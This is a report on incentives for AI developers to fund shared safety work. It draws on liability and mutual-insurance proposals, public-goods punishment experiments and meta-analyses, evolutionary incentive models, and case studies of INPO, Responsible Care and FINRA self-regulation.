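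Friedman expects developers to respond with joint agreements or a mutual insurer, a company owned by its policyholders. Many of the largest American law firms have set one up even though they compete with each other. A mutual could act as the paid enforcer by inspecting its members, charging riskier ones more and reserving its best coverage for those with stronger safeguards. In the example, a $100m inspection would cost each of the four developers $25m and save it $37.5m.

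*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) also favors a specialised insurer for AI catastrophes, ideally a mutual covering a few major developers. Trout works for a company that insures AI, though he states that it did not fund the research. He doubts such an insurer would appear without a carefully designed legal requirement to buy cover. Insurers have sometimes failed to control their customers' risks, or have set prices too low to gain market share. Some have encouraged customers to hide information.

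Sharing losses might also make a developer more careless, since its rivals would pay part of the bill. Friedman's main safeguard is that the rivals pay nothing until the responsible firm has exhausted its own money, so that firm still risks $50bn. If the rivals had to start paying at $20bn, the responsible firm would risk $30bn less and each of the others would pay $45bn. Friedman admits that bankrupting a firm could be unwise if it was close to an important safety advance, and suggests making it repay its rivals over time or lose access to government grants. He adds that any remaining carelessness would at least give rivals more reason to watch each other.

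Firms may struggle to monitor each other. In *Catastrophic Liability*, Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025) argue that many AI companies disclose too little about their testing and safeguards for outsiders to verify their safety claims. Competitors will be especially reluctant to open their systems to each other. The proposed formula may also fail to reward care. It uses computing power and revenue, which mostly measure size, so a careful large developer could owe more than a reckless small one.

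Shared liability gives developers a reason to protect a careless rival in court, because they all save money if it is not found liable. Friedman acknowledges that his rule would do little if courts rarely hold the first firm responsible. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on risks from AI, has published model bills that would make it easier for courts to do so. *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (Tsalidis, 2026) would hold developers of the most advanced models liable for catastrophes without proof of fault. *Frontier AI Product Liability Act* (Tsalidis, 2026) would let courts hold several companies in a model's supply chain responsible for the same harm. Unlike Friedman's rule, the second bill would not make a developer pay for a competitor's model merely because both are in the industry.

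The largest disasters might cost more than the whole industry could pay. Friedman cites an estimate that COVID-19 cost the United States $16tn, and developers that know a disaster would bankrupt them all have no financial reason to prevent damage beyond that point. Penalizing dangerous conduct before an accident avoids part of this problem because, as Polinsky and Shavell point out, the penalty can be much smaller than the eventual harm. If skipping a safety check adds a 1-in-1,000 chance of a $200bn disaster, a fine equal to the expected harm is $200m when detection is certain, which a large developer can pay.

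## Rewards and punishments in laboratory experiments

In laboratory experiments, many people punish free riders despite the incentive to leave punishment to others (second-order free riding), which should also stop developers from paying to punish one another. Punishment raises contributions sharply, but the gain does not always cover its cost.

### Paying to punish

In *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments*, Fehr and Gächter (1999) used a game much like the one with five developers. In each round, the four members of a group received 20 tokens each, and every token in the common fund returned 0.4 tokens to each member. Some groups stayed together for ten rounds, while other players joined a new group every round. Everyone played ten rounds with punishment and ten without. The 112 students who took part earned about $34 each for two hours, including $12.50 for turning up.

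In the rounds with punishment, players saw what each member had contributed and could assign punishment points. Each point cut the target's earnings for the round by 10%. One point cost the punisher 1 token, and ten points cost 30. A player interested only in money would never punish in the last round, and would therefore have no reason to punish in any earlier one. The players behaved very differently:

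| Groups | Punishment possible | Average contribution, all rounds | Average contribution, last round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changing every round | No | 3.7 of 20 | 1.9 of 20 |
| Changing every round | Yes | 11.5 of 20 | 12.3 of 20 |
| Fixed | No | 7.5 of 20 | 3.2 of 20 |
| Fixed | Yes | 17.0 of 20 | 18.2 of 20 |

Much of the effect came from the threat alone. When players who had spent ten rounds without punishment were first allowed to punish each other, contributions jumped before anyone had used a punishment point. In fixed groups, a player who gave at least 14 tokens less than the others' average received 6.8 punishment points, which took away about two-thirds of that player's earnings for the round. Punished players in these groups gave more in the next round in 89% of cases.

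Fehr and Gächter also ran sessions in which no two players met twice, so nobody could punish in the hope of a later benefit. Contributions were about as high as in the other groups whose members changed. They confirmed the pattern in 2002 in a larger experiment with six rounds and groups of four, again with new partners every round.

### When punishment pays for itself

Punishment reduces the earnings of both the punisher and the punished. If three members of a group contribute 17 tokens each and the fourth contributes nothing, the free rider finishes with 40.4 tokens and the others with 23.4 each. Seven punishment points from the other three would cost the free rider 28.3 tokens and the punishers about 8 in total. If the free rider then contributed 17 tokens a round, the group would earn 10.2 more tokens per round and need nearly four rounds to recover the combined loss.

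In the first round, groups with punishment earned roughly 40% less than groups without it. They were earning more by the fourth round when membership was fixed, and by the ninth when it changed. In the last round, they earned about 20% more with fixed membership and 10% more with changing membership.

In 2008, Simon Gächter, Elke Renner and Martin Sefton extended the game to 50 rounds, with groups of three. Bryner's *Threat of Punishment Works, Study Suggests* reports that players earned far more with punishment than without it, because they came to need it only rarely. But National Geographic's *Why punishment is worth it in the end* reports that average earnings dropped sharply in the last round, as some players took a risk and others punished without fear of the consequences.

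The players in that experiment punished anonymously, so their targets could not retaliate. Engelmann and Nikiforakis (2012), in *In the long-run we are all dead*, tested whether this mattered by running three versions of a 30-round game, each with ten groups of four. One version had no punishment and another had anonymous punishment. In the third, "rich" version, players could see who had punished whom and could retaliate, and each round continued until nobody wanted to punish further.

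| Version | Average contribution | Average earnings per round, rounds 16–30 |
|---|---|---|
| No punishment | 5.2 of 20 | 22.7 |
| Anonymous punishment | 13.5 of 20 | 27.7 |
| Rich punishment | 12.6 of 20 | 24.3 |

Contributions were about equally high in both versions with punishment, but only anonymous punishment clearly raised earnings. In the rich version, some players began feuds, and spending on punishment never declined. With only ten groups per version, the experiment could have missed a modest gain in earnings. Still, the rich version is much closer to business, where a company that loses a contract or is sued usually knows whom to blame.

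### Paying for a common enforcer

An enforcement office funded by dues would avoid some of these feuds, since no member punishes another directly. Toshio Yamagishi tested a simple version in Japan in 1986, with 128 people in groups of four playing twelve rounds. Besides contributing to the shared good, members could pay into a separate fund used to fine whoever had contributed least. Members contributed more when the fund existed, and people who distrusted others were especially willing to pay for it. Yamagishi then repeated the experiment with 48 American groups and got the same main results. The Americans trusted one another more and contributed more without sanctions, but he did not find the difference he had predicted in how much Americans and Japanese paid for sanctions.

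*Civic Engagement as a Second-Order Public Good*, by Kamei, Putterman and Tyran, reports an experiment in which members had to build the sanction scheme themselves. They kept doing so at high rates when it cost little compared with the benefit of the shared good. The enforcement office described earlier would easily meet that condition, since it costs the five developers $6m a year and protects a gain of $50m.

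People may also come to prefer enforcement once they have seen it work. In 2006, Özgür Gürerk, Bernd Irlenbusch and Bettina Rockenbach let 84 students choose, in each of 30 rounds, between a group with sanctions and one without. About a third chose the group with sanctions at the start, and more than nine in ten were in it by the end. By then, almost everyone in that group contributed fully, while contributions in the other group had fallen to nearly nothing.

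This is encouraging for a voluntary industry body, but each group's fund paid only its own members, so a student who avoided sanctions also gave up the benefits of cooperation. A developer that stays out of an industry body, however, can still download the tools its members publish.

### Rewards compared with punishments

James Andreoni, William Harbaugh and Lise Vesterlund compared rewards and punishments in 2003, in a game for pairs. One player divided $2.40, and the other could then spend a cent to raise or lower the first player's earnings by five cents. The threat of punishment mostly eliminated very selfish offers. Rewards alone had little effect, and the two together raised offers the most.

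Sefton, Shupp and Walker compared rewards with sanctions in a public goods game played in groups of four over ten rounds. A reward transferred money between players, so it cost the group nothing overall, whereas a sanction cost both the player who imposed it and the player who received it. A reward could therefore leave the group better off than a sanction would, even if it raised contributions by less. The estimated effects of both were too imprecise to rule out no effect.

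The best overall estimate comes from *Reward, Punishment, and Cooperation*, a 2011 meta-analysis by Balliet, Mulder and Van Lange that statistically combined 187 results from 76 papers. Each effect is the difference between cooperation with and without the incentive, divided by the standard deviation, which measures how much individuals vary. Punishment had an average effect of 0.70, which means that a typical person facing it cooperates more than roughly 76% of people who do not face it. Rewards had an average effect of 0.51, which corresponds to roughly 70%. The difference between the two effects was not statistically significant.

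| Type of experiment | Effect of punishment | Effect of rewards |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.70 | 0.51 |
| One round | 0.32 | 0.16 |
| Repeated rounds | 0.87 | 0.81 |
| Incentive costs the giver money | 0.78 | 0.97 |
| Incentive is free to the giver | 0.52 | 0.32 |

Rewards and punishments both work much better when people meet repeatedly. Among experiments that used Fehr and Gächter's method, punishment had an effect size of 1.02 in fixed groups and only 0.37 in groups whose members changed. Balliet and colleagues suggest that costly incentives work better because paying for them shows that the giver cares about the group. However, only eight of the reward studies made the giver pay, so the estimate of 0.97 for costly rewards is uncertain. Group size made no detectable difference, though almost all the groups had between two and sixteen members. Punishment by fellow players seemed more effective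 than punishment by an authority, but the difference disappeared when the analysis controlled for cost.

Effects vary widely around these averages. The 90% prediction interval for punishment runs from slightly below zero to 1.58, so punishment in a new setting could have no effect or an extremely large one. The meta-analysis measures cooperation, not earnings, and Balliet and colleagues warn that an incentive that raises cooperation may still be wasteful.

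### Punishing the people who contribute

Some of that variation reflects where the players live. In 2008, Benedikt Herrmann, Christian Thöni and Simon Gächter published results from sixteen participant pools around the world. All participants played ten rounds in fixed groups of four. By Balliet and colleagues' measure, the effect of punishment was 2.14 in Australia, 1.64 in South Korea and 1.36 in the United States. In Ukraine, Greece, Saudi Arabia and Oman, it was indistinguishable from zero.

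The main reason was that players in some places punished people who had contributed at least as much as they had. Herrmann and his colleagues called this antisocial punishment. It may be revenge for an earlier penalty, or resentment of people whose generosity makes others look bad. People who expect it have less reason to contribute. Fuster and Meier cite the experiment as evidence that indiscriminate punishment can lose its effect on cooperation and cause large losses. A 2013 study that pooled results from eighteen societies found that punishment works better where people generally trust one another.

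An AI developer has a commercial motive for antisocial punishment that these players lacked, because a penalty weakens a competitor whether or not that competitor contributes. If members can propose penalties against each other, a large developer could accuse a smaller one over a technicality. A rule that lets the enforcer fine only firms that have paid less than their published share can prevent much of this. The risk is greater when members contribute in kind, because they may disagree in good faith about what a dataset or a draft standard is worth.

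### When a fine becomes a price

A fine can also backfire by changing how people see the rule. In a study published in 2000, Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini followed ten Israeli nurseries for 20 weeks. Some parents collected their children late, which forced teachers to stay. After four weeks, six of the nurseries introduced a fine of 10 shekels, roughly $3, for parents who were more than ten minutes late. Lateness at those nurseries roughly doubled over the next few weeks and stayed high after they dropped the fine. Gneezy and Rustichini argued that parents had felt guilty about imposing on the teachers but now believed they were buying a service.

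Ann Tenbrunsel and David Messick had found something similar in 1999 in experiments closer to industry regulation. Participants acted as managers of polluting companies whose industry had agreed to limit emissions. In two of these studies, the managers cooperated less when a sanction was added, with effect sizes that Balliet and colleagues calculated as −0.43 and −0.67. Participants had begun to treat an ethical decision as a business decision. The studies were small and no real money was at stake. In a further study, one sanction appeared to raise cooperation and another to lower it, but neither estimate was precise. Balliet and colleagues infer from this research that a strong, inescapable penalty can still work despite such side effects.

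In the common-fund game, a developer that withheld its contribution and paid a $1m fine would still be $5m better off, and could claim that it had paid what it owed. Developers that had been contributing out of obligation or fear of embarrassment could then contribute less. Ostrom's villages also punished first offences lightly, but they raised the penalty for repeat offenders, whereas the nursery fine stayed the same however often a parent was late. A small first fine is therefore safer if the rules specify from the start that the next one will exceed the gain from withholding.

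### Reward first, punishment later

Evolutionary models study how behaviour spreads when people or firms copy those who earn more. In 2015, Xiaojie Chen, Tatsuya Sasaki, Åke Brännström and Ulf Dieckmann used one to work out how an institution should divide a fixed budget between rewards and penalties. Their answer was "first carrot, then stick". The institution should spend on rewards while contributors are few, because each then receives a large share of the money, and switch to penalties once free riders are few, because each then faces a large share of the penalties.

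Suppose a regulator of the five developers can spend $20m a year, and each dollar either adds a dollar to contributors' earnings or takes a dollar from free riders. A developer will contribute if doing so earns it a reward, or avoids a penalty, of more than $6m.

| Others contributing | Its reward if it contributes | Its penalty if it does not |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $20m | $4m |
| 1 | $10m | $5m |
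| 2 | $6.7m | $6.7m |
| 3 | $5m | $10m |
| 4 | $4m | $20m |

With rewards alone, three developers contribute, but a fourth does not because it would receive only $5m. No developer is willing to go first if the regulator uses only penalties. If the regulator starts with rewards and switches to penalties once three developers contribute, all five end up contributing and it no longer has to pay out anything. Using either instrument alone would require a budget of more than $30m, while the switch requires just over $18m. The main difficulty may be political, since the early contributors will lobby to keep their rewards.

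Duong, Durbac and Han (2025), in *Cost of institutional incentives for promoting cooperation in 2×2 games*, fix the size of the incentive instead of the budget. The institution adds *θ* to each contributor's earnings or subtracts it from each free rider's. In a population of *N*, it spends *j* × *θ*/*a* in a round to reward *j* contributors and (*N* − *j*) × *θ*/*b* to punish the rest, where *a* and *b* measure how efficiently it delivers each incentive. The mixed scheme uses whichever is cheaper at the time. The population is cooperative for at least a share *ω* of the time if

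*θ* ≥ *D* + ln(*ω*/(1 − *ω*)) / ((*N* − 1) × *β*),

where *D* is the average amount by which contributors earn less than free riders and *β* is how strongly firms respond to differences in earnings.

In the common-fund game, *D* is $10m, because a free rider always finishes $10m ahead of a contributor in the same group. With five firms, *β* = 1 and a target of 95%, the incentive must be at least $10.7m. A developer that calculates its own gain from withholding would contribute for an incentive of just over $6m, so firms that copy their most profitable rival cost more to influence.

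If the incentive is $11m, both instruments are equally efficient, and the number of contributors rises by one a year from one to four, rewards alone cost 11 × (1 + 2 + 3 + 4) = $110m over the four years. Penalties alone also cost $110m, while the mixed scheme costs 11 × (1 + 2 + 2 + 1) = $66m. Duong and colleagues assume that the institution knows how many contribute. They also assume that punishing costs it money, so a regulator that can collect fines cheaply should switch to penalties sooner.

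*Co-evolution of social reward and punishment under institutional interventions* (Nguyen, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) adds players who reward or punish one another. If *y* is the share of defectors and each act costs *ε*, a punisher earns *ε* × *y* less than an ordinary cooperator, and a rewarder earns *ε* × (1 − *y*) less. If one player in five defects and each act costs $1m, punishing costs an average of $0.2m per encounter and rewarding costs $0.8m. As either one reduces defection, punishing therefore becomes cheaper and rewarding more expensive.

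Rewards are better than punishments for total welfare. A player who spends $1m to give another $3m raises the total by $2m, while one who spends $1m to take $3m from another reduces it by $4m. In the model, punishment by peers raised cooperation most, but rewards by peers did more for welfare. An institution improved both cooperation and welfare by subsidising players who rewarded or punished others, while subsidising ordinary cooperators achieved little. Of the penalties, only the one on defectors worked consistently. These results suggest spending public money on the enforcement office before contributors. However, they come from very large populations and from players on a grid with four neighbours each, so they are a weak guide to an industry of five.

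Rewards also work better than penalties when firms can refuse to take part. *Evolution of Coordination Through Institutional Incentives* (Ogbo, Song and Han, 2025) models pairs of firms that would profit from adopting different technologies and can sign an agreement to do so. An institution uses a limited budget either to reward firms that keep the agreement or to punish those that break it. In the main comparison, rewards produced more coordination at every budget, and the gap was especially large when the budget was small. A firm can avoid the penalty by never signing, so penalties suit a compulsory levy better than a voluntary pledge.

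### From students to companies

The leading AI developers are few and will deal with each other repeatedly, like the groups in which incentives worked best. Decisions by committee may help too. Kamei and Tabero (2021) found that teams sustained cooperation better than individuals when sanctions were available, because they used punishment more effectively. When teams could vote on a formal scheme, they chose penalties large enough to deter free riding.

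Emotion is less likely to carry over. Fehr and Gächter asked 33 people who had not played the game to imagine meeting someone who gave 2 francs when the others had given 14 to 18. Their median anger was 6 on a 7-point scale, and Fehr and Gächter think such anger explains why people punish when they gain nothing from it. Executives get angry too, but they have to justify a costly dispute to shareholders. Developers will probably punish each other less often than students do when it brings no profit, and more often when it hurts a competitor. Their lawyers also make retaliation easier. Penalties from an independent office therefore look more promising than penalties from rivals.

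The laboratory penalties were also much larger than those an industry body could impose. A free rider could lose two-thirds of a round's earnings within minutes of withholding a contribution, but no industry body could take two-thirds of a developer's annual revenue over unpaid dues. Players also saw exactly what everyone had given. When experimenters made this information unreliable, punishment raised contributions only modestly and lowered average earnings, even over many rounds. The large effects in the meta-analysis are therefore closer to an upper limit for AI developers than to a forecast, except for cash dues that an auditor can easily check.

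Repeated interaction helps only while firms expect it to continue. Cooperation in the 50-round game weakened at the end, and a developer that believes its next model will decide who wins the market may act as if it were in the last round. An industry fund could reduce that risk by collecting several years' dues in advance, while its members still expect to need each other.

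## Self-regulation with and without sanctions in other industries

American nuclear operators, chemical manufacturers and stockbrokers each have a self-regulatory body, through which the industry sets and enforces rules for its own members. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) inspects nuclear plants. The chemical industry's main trade association runs Responsible Care, an environmental and safety programme. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) supervises firms that trade securities for the public. Members fund all three, but the consequences of ignoring the rules can range from a slight loss of goodwill to the loss of a member's entire business.

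| | INPO | Responsible Care | FINRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays | Plant operators, through dues | Chemical companies, through association dues | Securities firms, through fees |
| What members owe | Dues, operating data, loaned staff and high operating standards | Dues and a management system that follows the programme's codes | Fees, records and compliance with FINRA's rules and securities law |
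| How failure comes to light | Visits by expert teams | Self-assessment at first, outside auditors from 2005 | Examinations, trading data and complaints |
| What a failing member faces | A poor grade, higher premiums, pressure on its executives | Offers of help and, in theory, expulsion | Fines, suspension or expulsion |
| Who stands behind the sanction | Insurers and the nuclear regulator | Nobody | The Securities and Exchange Commission |

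The most a voluntary body can take from a member is the value of membership. In the five-developer game, that value would have to exceed the $6m a developer gains by withholding its contribution, and by a wide margin if the body seldom catches offenders. Chemical companies had little to lose because, as Jennifer Nash points out, firms can enjoy many benefits of a trade association, such as its lobbying, without joining. By contrast, a nuclear operator outside INPO would struggle to get insurance, and few stockbrokers can legally trade outside FINRA.

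### Nuclear operators after Three Mile Island

In March 1979 a reactor at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania partly melted. A valve had stuck open, and the operators misread their instruments and cut back the emergency cooling. Very little radiation escaped, but the accident turned the public against nuclear power, including plants that other companies ran well. A panel set up by President Carter recommended an industry body, according to Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010), and the utilities founded INPO before the end of the year.

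The utilities wanted to protect themselves. The *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the federal agency that licenses reactors, explains that they supported INPO because any one operator's actions affect all the others. Federal law also makes every reactor owner help pay for a serious accident at anyone's plant. Rees's *Hostages of Each Other* (1994) gave the first detailed account of what followed.

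Roughly every two years, INPO sends each plant a team of its own staff and engineers on loan from other operators to watch the control room, the maintenance crews and the managers at work. INPO then grades the plant from 1, the best, to 5. It keeps the reports confidential, which makes plant staff more willing to admit problems but prevents the public from checking INPO's judgement. NRC chair Ho Nieh told Camacho (*A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman*, 2026) that INPO's process is far more intrusive than anything his own agency does.

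A bad grade has consequences even though INPO cannot fine anyone. The operators' mutual insurer considers the grades when it sets premiums. Devanney, who writes a combative newsletter on nuclear power, thinks a plant outside INPO would find it nearly impossible to get insurance. The chief executives also meet every year, and INPO's head tells them how each company's plants are doing. In a presentation at CISAC, a security research centre at Stanford University, former INPO head James Ellis listed the executives' involvement, numerical grades and insurance rates among the reasons for INPO's success.

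Some members resisted INPO in its first five years, according to slides from CSIS, a Washington think tank. Senior executives reviewed the organisation and gave it more authority. If a company still fails to improve, INPO can take its complaint to the company's board. INPO's pressure has sometimes led to new management or a plant shutdown.

The Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania shows how slowly that pressure can work. INPO had criticised the plant for years without getting its owner, Philadelphia Electric, to make the necessary changes. In March 1987 the NRC learned that control-room operators had been sleeping on duty and ordered the plant to close. INPO then examined the owner's recovery plan, found it inadequate and told the board so in early 1988. The company's two top executives soon left. INPO's criticism had much more effect once the NRC had closed the plant and the owner needed approval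 to restart it.

The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) has no legal authority over utilities, as the GAO, Congress's audit office, explained in its 1991 report *Nuclear Regulation*. But INPO can show its findings to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which can close a reactor. King and Lenox report in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000) that INPO had shared its findings with the NRC twice, and that one of these cases ended in a shutdown.

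### How much of the improvement is due to INPO

The United States has had no reactor accident comparable to Three Mile Island since INPO began its work, but this is weaker evidence of INPO's effect than it seems. American power reactors have run for roughly 5,000 reactor-years, about 500 of them before the end of 1979. If the risk per reactor-year had never changed, a single accident would have had a one in ten chance of falling in that early period. The accident also led to INPO's creation, so the years before INPO were certain to include an accident, which biases a before-and-after comparison in INPO's favor.

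American reactors produced about 56% of their maximum possible output in 1980 and 88% in 2000, and emergency shutdowns became much rarer. Camacho cites 1998 MIT research that modelled INPO's effects and found fewer unexpected shutdowns and more time at full power.

At the same time, the NRC also rewrote its requirements after Three Mile Island, operators gained experience, and some states opened their electricity markets to competition. The economists Lucas Davis and Catherine Wolfram estimated in 2012 that deregulation and the consolidation of ownership raised the output of the affected reactors by about 10%. Nearly every operator joined INPO at once, so researchers have no American non-members to compare them with. INPO probably improved safety, since its inspections found specific faults that operators then fixed, but the size of the improvement is unknown.

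INPO does not catch every problem. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio discovered that leaking acid had eaten through the thick steel of the reactor's lid, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold back the pressure. Neither INPO nor the NRC had noticed the damage during years of inspections.

Much of what INPO asks for pays for itself. An INPO executive told Camacho that recovering from even a simple emergency shutdown costs about $10m, so operators gain directly from following good maintenance advice. INPO's record is therefore weaker evidence about activities that bring a firm no profit, such as maintaining a public incident database.

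INPO membership may not stay universal without a law as new reactor companies enter the industry. Camacho found that only one of nine companies in a federal programme for advanced reactors had joined INPO's scheme for suppliers. Most of these companies have never built a reactor and have yet to see any savings from membership. One of them, Aalo Atomics, said it was too early to commit because it did not yet know how the NRC would oversee small reactors.

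Insurers may eventually push the newcomers to join INPO, but the NRC is also planning fewer inspections of existing plants, partly because it trusts the industry's safety culture. In 1991 GAO found that the NRC did not routinely use INPO's evaluations in place of its own inspections. If the NRC starts doing so, operators will face less of the independent regulatory threat that made them listen to INPO.

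### Responsible Care without penalties

The chemical industry faced a similar loss of trust. In 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990. People who did not live near a plant hardly distinguished between companies. In 1989 the Chemical Manufacturers Association, now the American Chemistry Council, made Responsible Care a condition of membership.

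The programme's six codes contained more than 100 management practices in areas such as pollution, worker safety and emergency planning. They specified procedures but let each company choose its own targets. A firm could meet the requirement for continuing waste reduction by redesigning a production process or by using less paper in its offices. Each firm graded its own progress every year, and its chief executive signed the form. A member of the association's board called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". By the time of King and Lenox's research, the association had not expelled any company for failing to meet the codes.

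King and Lenox tested whether members reduced their pollution faster than other chemical companies. They used data from 1987 to 1996 in the federal Toxic Release Inventory, to which factories must report their emissions of listed chemicals. Their sample covered 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 firms, of which 130 were members in 1990 and 160 in 1996. They gave more weight to more toxic chemicals. They then estimated each plant's expected emissions from its size and its branch of the industry, and measured how far its actual emissions were above or below that estimate.

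Large, well-known companies were more likely to belong to the programme, presumably because the industry's bad reputation could hurt them most. Companies that polluted more than expected for their size and branch of the industry were also more likely to belong, as one would expect if bad performers could use membership as cover without changing their behaviour.

After 1990, members improved more slowly than non-members. The gap in the main comparison of firms was 0.045 a year, on a scale where 1 is the standard deviation of plants' emissions around the expected level. That is small for one year but would add up to 0.27 over six. King and Lenox also compared each firm with itself before and after it joined or left. They again found slower improvement during membership, but the difference was not statistically significant, partly because so few firms changed status. They therefore advise caution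 about claiming that the programme did harm, and are more confident that it did not make members improve faster than non-members.

The industry as a whole cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the period. In the firm-level estimates, non-members reduced emissions 10.8 percentage points a year faster from 1990 than before, while members did so only 1.7 points faster. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have drawn critics' attention to the companies outside it. Members may also have looked worse in 1990 because they reported their emissions more fully.

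Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, in *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, doubted that these comparisons had accounted for why firms join. A company that finds it hard to cut pollution may join to get help, and its slow progress would then make the programme look harmful. They used conditions at a firm's other plants to predict membership. For example, strict local rules at a plant in New Jersey might make Dow Chemical more likely to join, but they should not directly affect how much a Dow plant in Louisiana pollutes. This reasoning fails if a company copies cleaner technology from one of its plants to another.

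The study covered 2,735 plants and 1,523 firms from 1988 to 2001. Members' plants did not reduce pollution relative to output any faster than similar plants outside the programme. The study used the number of employees as a rough measure of output. In some versions of the analysis, membership raised toxicity-weighted air pollution by 7–9%, enough to cancel about a year of the industry's usual reductions.

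The main evidence in the programme's favour is a lower accident rate. Over the same years, members' plants had fewer accidents than comparable plants elsewhere, with 0.66 fewer a year per 100 plants by one method and 2.99 fewer by another. The size of the benefit is uncertain, but it would make sense for the programme to affect accidents and emissions differently. An explosion damages the company's own plant and makes the news, whereas routine emissions cost the company little and attract less attention.

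The programme also seems to have protected the industry's reputation. Barnett and King's *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* found that an accident at one chemical company did more harm to the others after Bhopal, and less after Responsible Care began. Members therefore got part of what they wanted without reducing pollution any faster. King and Lenox note that a trade association can solve its problem by improving its image, while fishermen who agree to limit their catch cannot. AI developers that create a joint safety body to reassure the public would also be tempted to improve their image instead of their safety.

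### Outside auditors make little difference

As government rules expanded, the share of Responsible Care's requirements that went beyond the law fell from 87% in 1988 to 25% by 2002, according to Quality Digest. Performance had levelled off in some areas, and outsiders were calling for independent oversight. After a heated debate among members, the association required every company to have an outside auditor certify its management system, starting in 2005.

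*The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) covers 1,136 plants from 1996 to 2010. It compares the change in accidents at members' plants after certification with the change at other plants over the same period, and finds no statistically significant effect on the frequency or severity of accidents. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (2019) applies a similar analysis to emissions from 821 plants and also finds no discernible effect on average. These results do not rule out a modest benefit, but they do not support the idea that the programme lacked only audits.

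This is probably because the auditors certify a management system, and a company can have a written policy, trained staff and scheduled reviews and still emit as much as before. The auditors also have a reason to be lenient, because the company hires them. An INPO team, by contrast, watches people run the plant and tells the owner's insurer and competitors how well they did.

The industry association's own report gives a more favourable picture. The American Chemistry Council's *Responsible Care Safety By The Numbers 2026* (2026) reports more than 2,000 outside audits since 2004, and a 24% fall since 2017 in the most serious category of leaks, fires and similar events. It gives no figures for companies outside the programme, so the improvement could have come from better technology or stricter laws. Certification is still spreading, and in February 2026 Canada's chemical association agreed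 to make the American model its members' only route to certification, according to Chemical Processing's *ACC, Canada's CIAC Align Responsible Care Certifications* (2026).

### FINRA and compulsory membership

American law requires almost every firm that trades securities for the public to belong to a registered association, so firms cannot avoid supervision by declining to join. The only general association is FINRA, formed in 2007 when the industry's older association, founded in the 1930s, merged with the regulatory arm of the New York Stock Exchange. At the end of 2023, FINRA oversaw about 3,300 firms and more than 600,000 brokers.

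The firms that FINRA regulates pay for it. FINRA collects more than $1bn a year, mainly through charges based on each firm's revenue, number of brokers and trading. If a firm does not pay, FINRA can suspend it after 21 days' notice. The penalty for not contributing is therefore fast and certain, and FINRA only needs to check whether the firm has paid.

FINRA also enforces compliance duties, such as dealing fairly with customers and keeping accurate records. Its examiners visit firms, and its computers search trading data for signs of manipulation. In the early 2020s it imposed fines of roughly $50m to $100m in a typical year, barred a couple of hundred people from the industry and expelled a handful of firms. Its largest fine, in 2021, was $57m, about 6% of the 2020 revenue of Robinhood, a share-trading app that had misled customers and suffered serious outages.

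FINRA relies on the threat of exclusion to enforce its fines. In 2011 a federal appeals court ruled that it cannot sue to collect them. Firms pay because FINRA can suspend them if they don't, but a broker who has left the industry for good can ignore the fine. FINRA keeps the money it collects, which could tempt it to fine more often, so its published policy is to keep fines out of staff pay and its ordinary budget.

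The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal markets regulator, backs and supervises FINRA. It approves FINRA's rules, inspects its work and hears appeals from firms that FINRA has punished. Public supervision also reduces the antitrust risk of private enforcement. A court may treat an agreement among competitors to shut out a rival as an illegal boycott, but FINRA has much stronger protection when it expels a firm under rules that the SEC has approved. *Self-regulating industry behavior* (1992) names free riding and antitrust law as the main obstacles to industry codes, and gives the securities industry under the SEC as an example of self-regulation that works.

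FINRA and its predecessor association nevertheless missed two of the largest frauds in American history. Bernard Madoff, who had held senior positions in the association, ran his fraud for decades from the offices of a member firm. Between 2003 and 2005, at least five sources warned the association that certificates sold by Allen Stanford's group might be fraudulent, but staff doubted that the certificates counted as securities and did not pursue the matter far enough. Investors lost billions of dollars before Stanford's scheme collapsed in 2009.

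FINRA's penalties also leave many offenders working in the industry. The economists Mark Egan, Gregor Matvos and Amit Seru examined the records of American financial advisers from 2005 to 2015 and found that 7% had a history of misconduct. About half of the advisers who committed misconduct lost their jobs, but 44% of that group found new jobs in the industry within a year. Past offenders were five times as likely as the average adviser to commit misconduct.

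Some critics think FINRA is too close to the firms that pay for it, while others object to a private company having the power to end a person's career. In 2024 a federal appeals court partly agreed with the second group, holding that FINRA probably cannot expel a firm through its fast-track procedure until the SEC has had a chance to review the decision. FINRA can still expel firms, but more slowly than before.

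There is no group of similar firms outside FINRA to compare its members with, so its effect on misconduct is as hard to measure as INPO's effect on nuclear safety. But thousands of competing firms do pay for this common regulator every year, because they cannot trade otherwise.

### Which conditions AI developers meet

King and Lenox concluded that self-regulation probably needs sanctions from "informed outsiders", meaning people who can judge a company's performance and have no stake in it. Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* similarly puts direct sanctions first and impartial checks second, and adds that members need a forum to revise the rules. The three cases support this view, but also show that some of these conditions can make up for the lack of others.

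AI developers clearly meet the condition of being few in number, since only a handful of companies train the most capable models, compared with the several dozen utilities that founded INPO. In a small group, chief executives can put pressure on each other in person and easily see who is missing. A small membership is not essential, however, since FINRA supervises thousands of firms that the law requires to join. A club of American chief executives would have difficulty reaching smaller AI developers and those in other countries.

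AI developers share a reputation only in part. Trout argues that an "AI Three Mile Island" would damage the whole industry, which gives each developer an interest in its rivals' safety. But the utilities that founded INPO mostly had local monopolies, so a neighbour's accident brought them no new customers. AI developers compete directly. Suppose an accident at one company costs each rival $2bn through new regulation and public distrust, but brings it $3bn from customers who switch. The rival then gains $1bn and has no financial reason to help prevent the accident. If a disaster stopped people from using AI altogether, rivals would lose money too, so developers' shared interest in prevention is strongest for the worst accidents.

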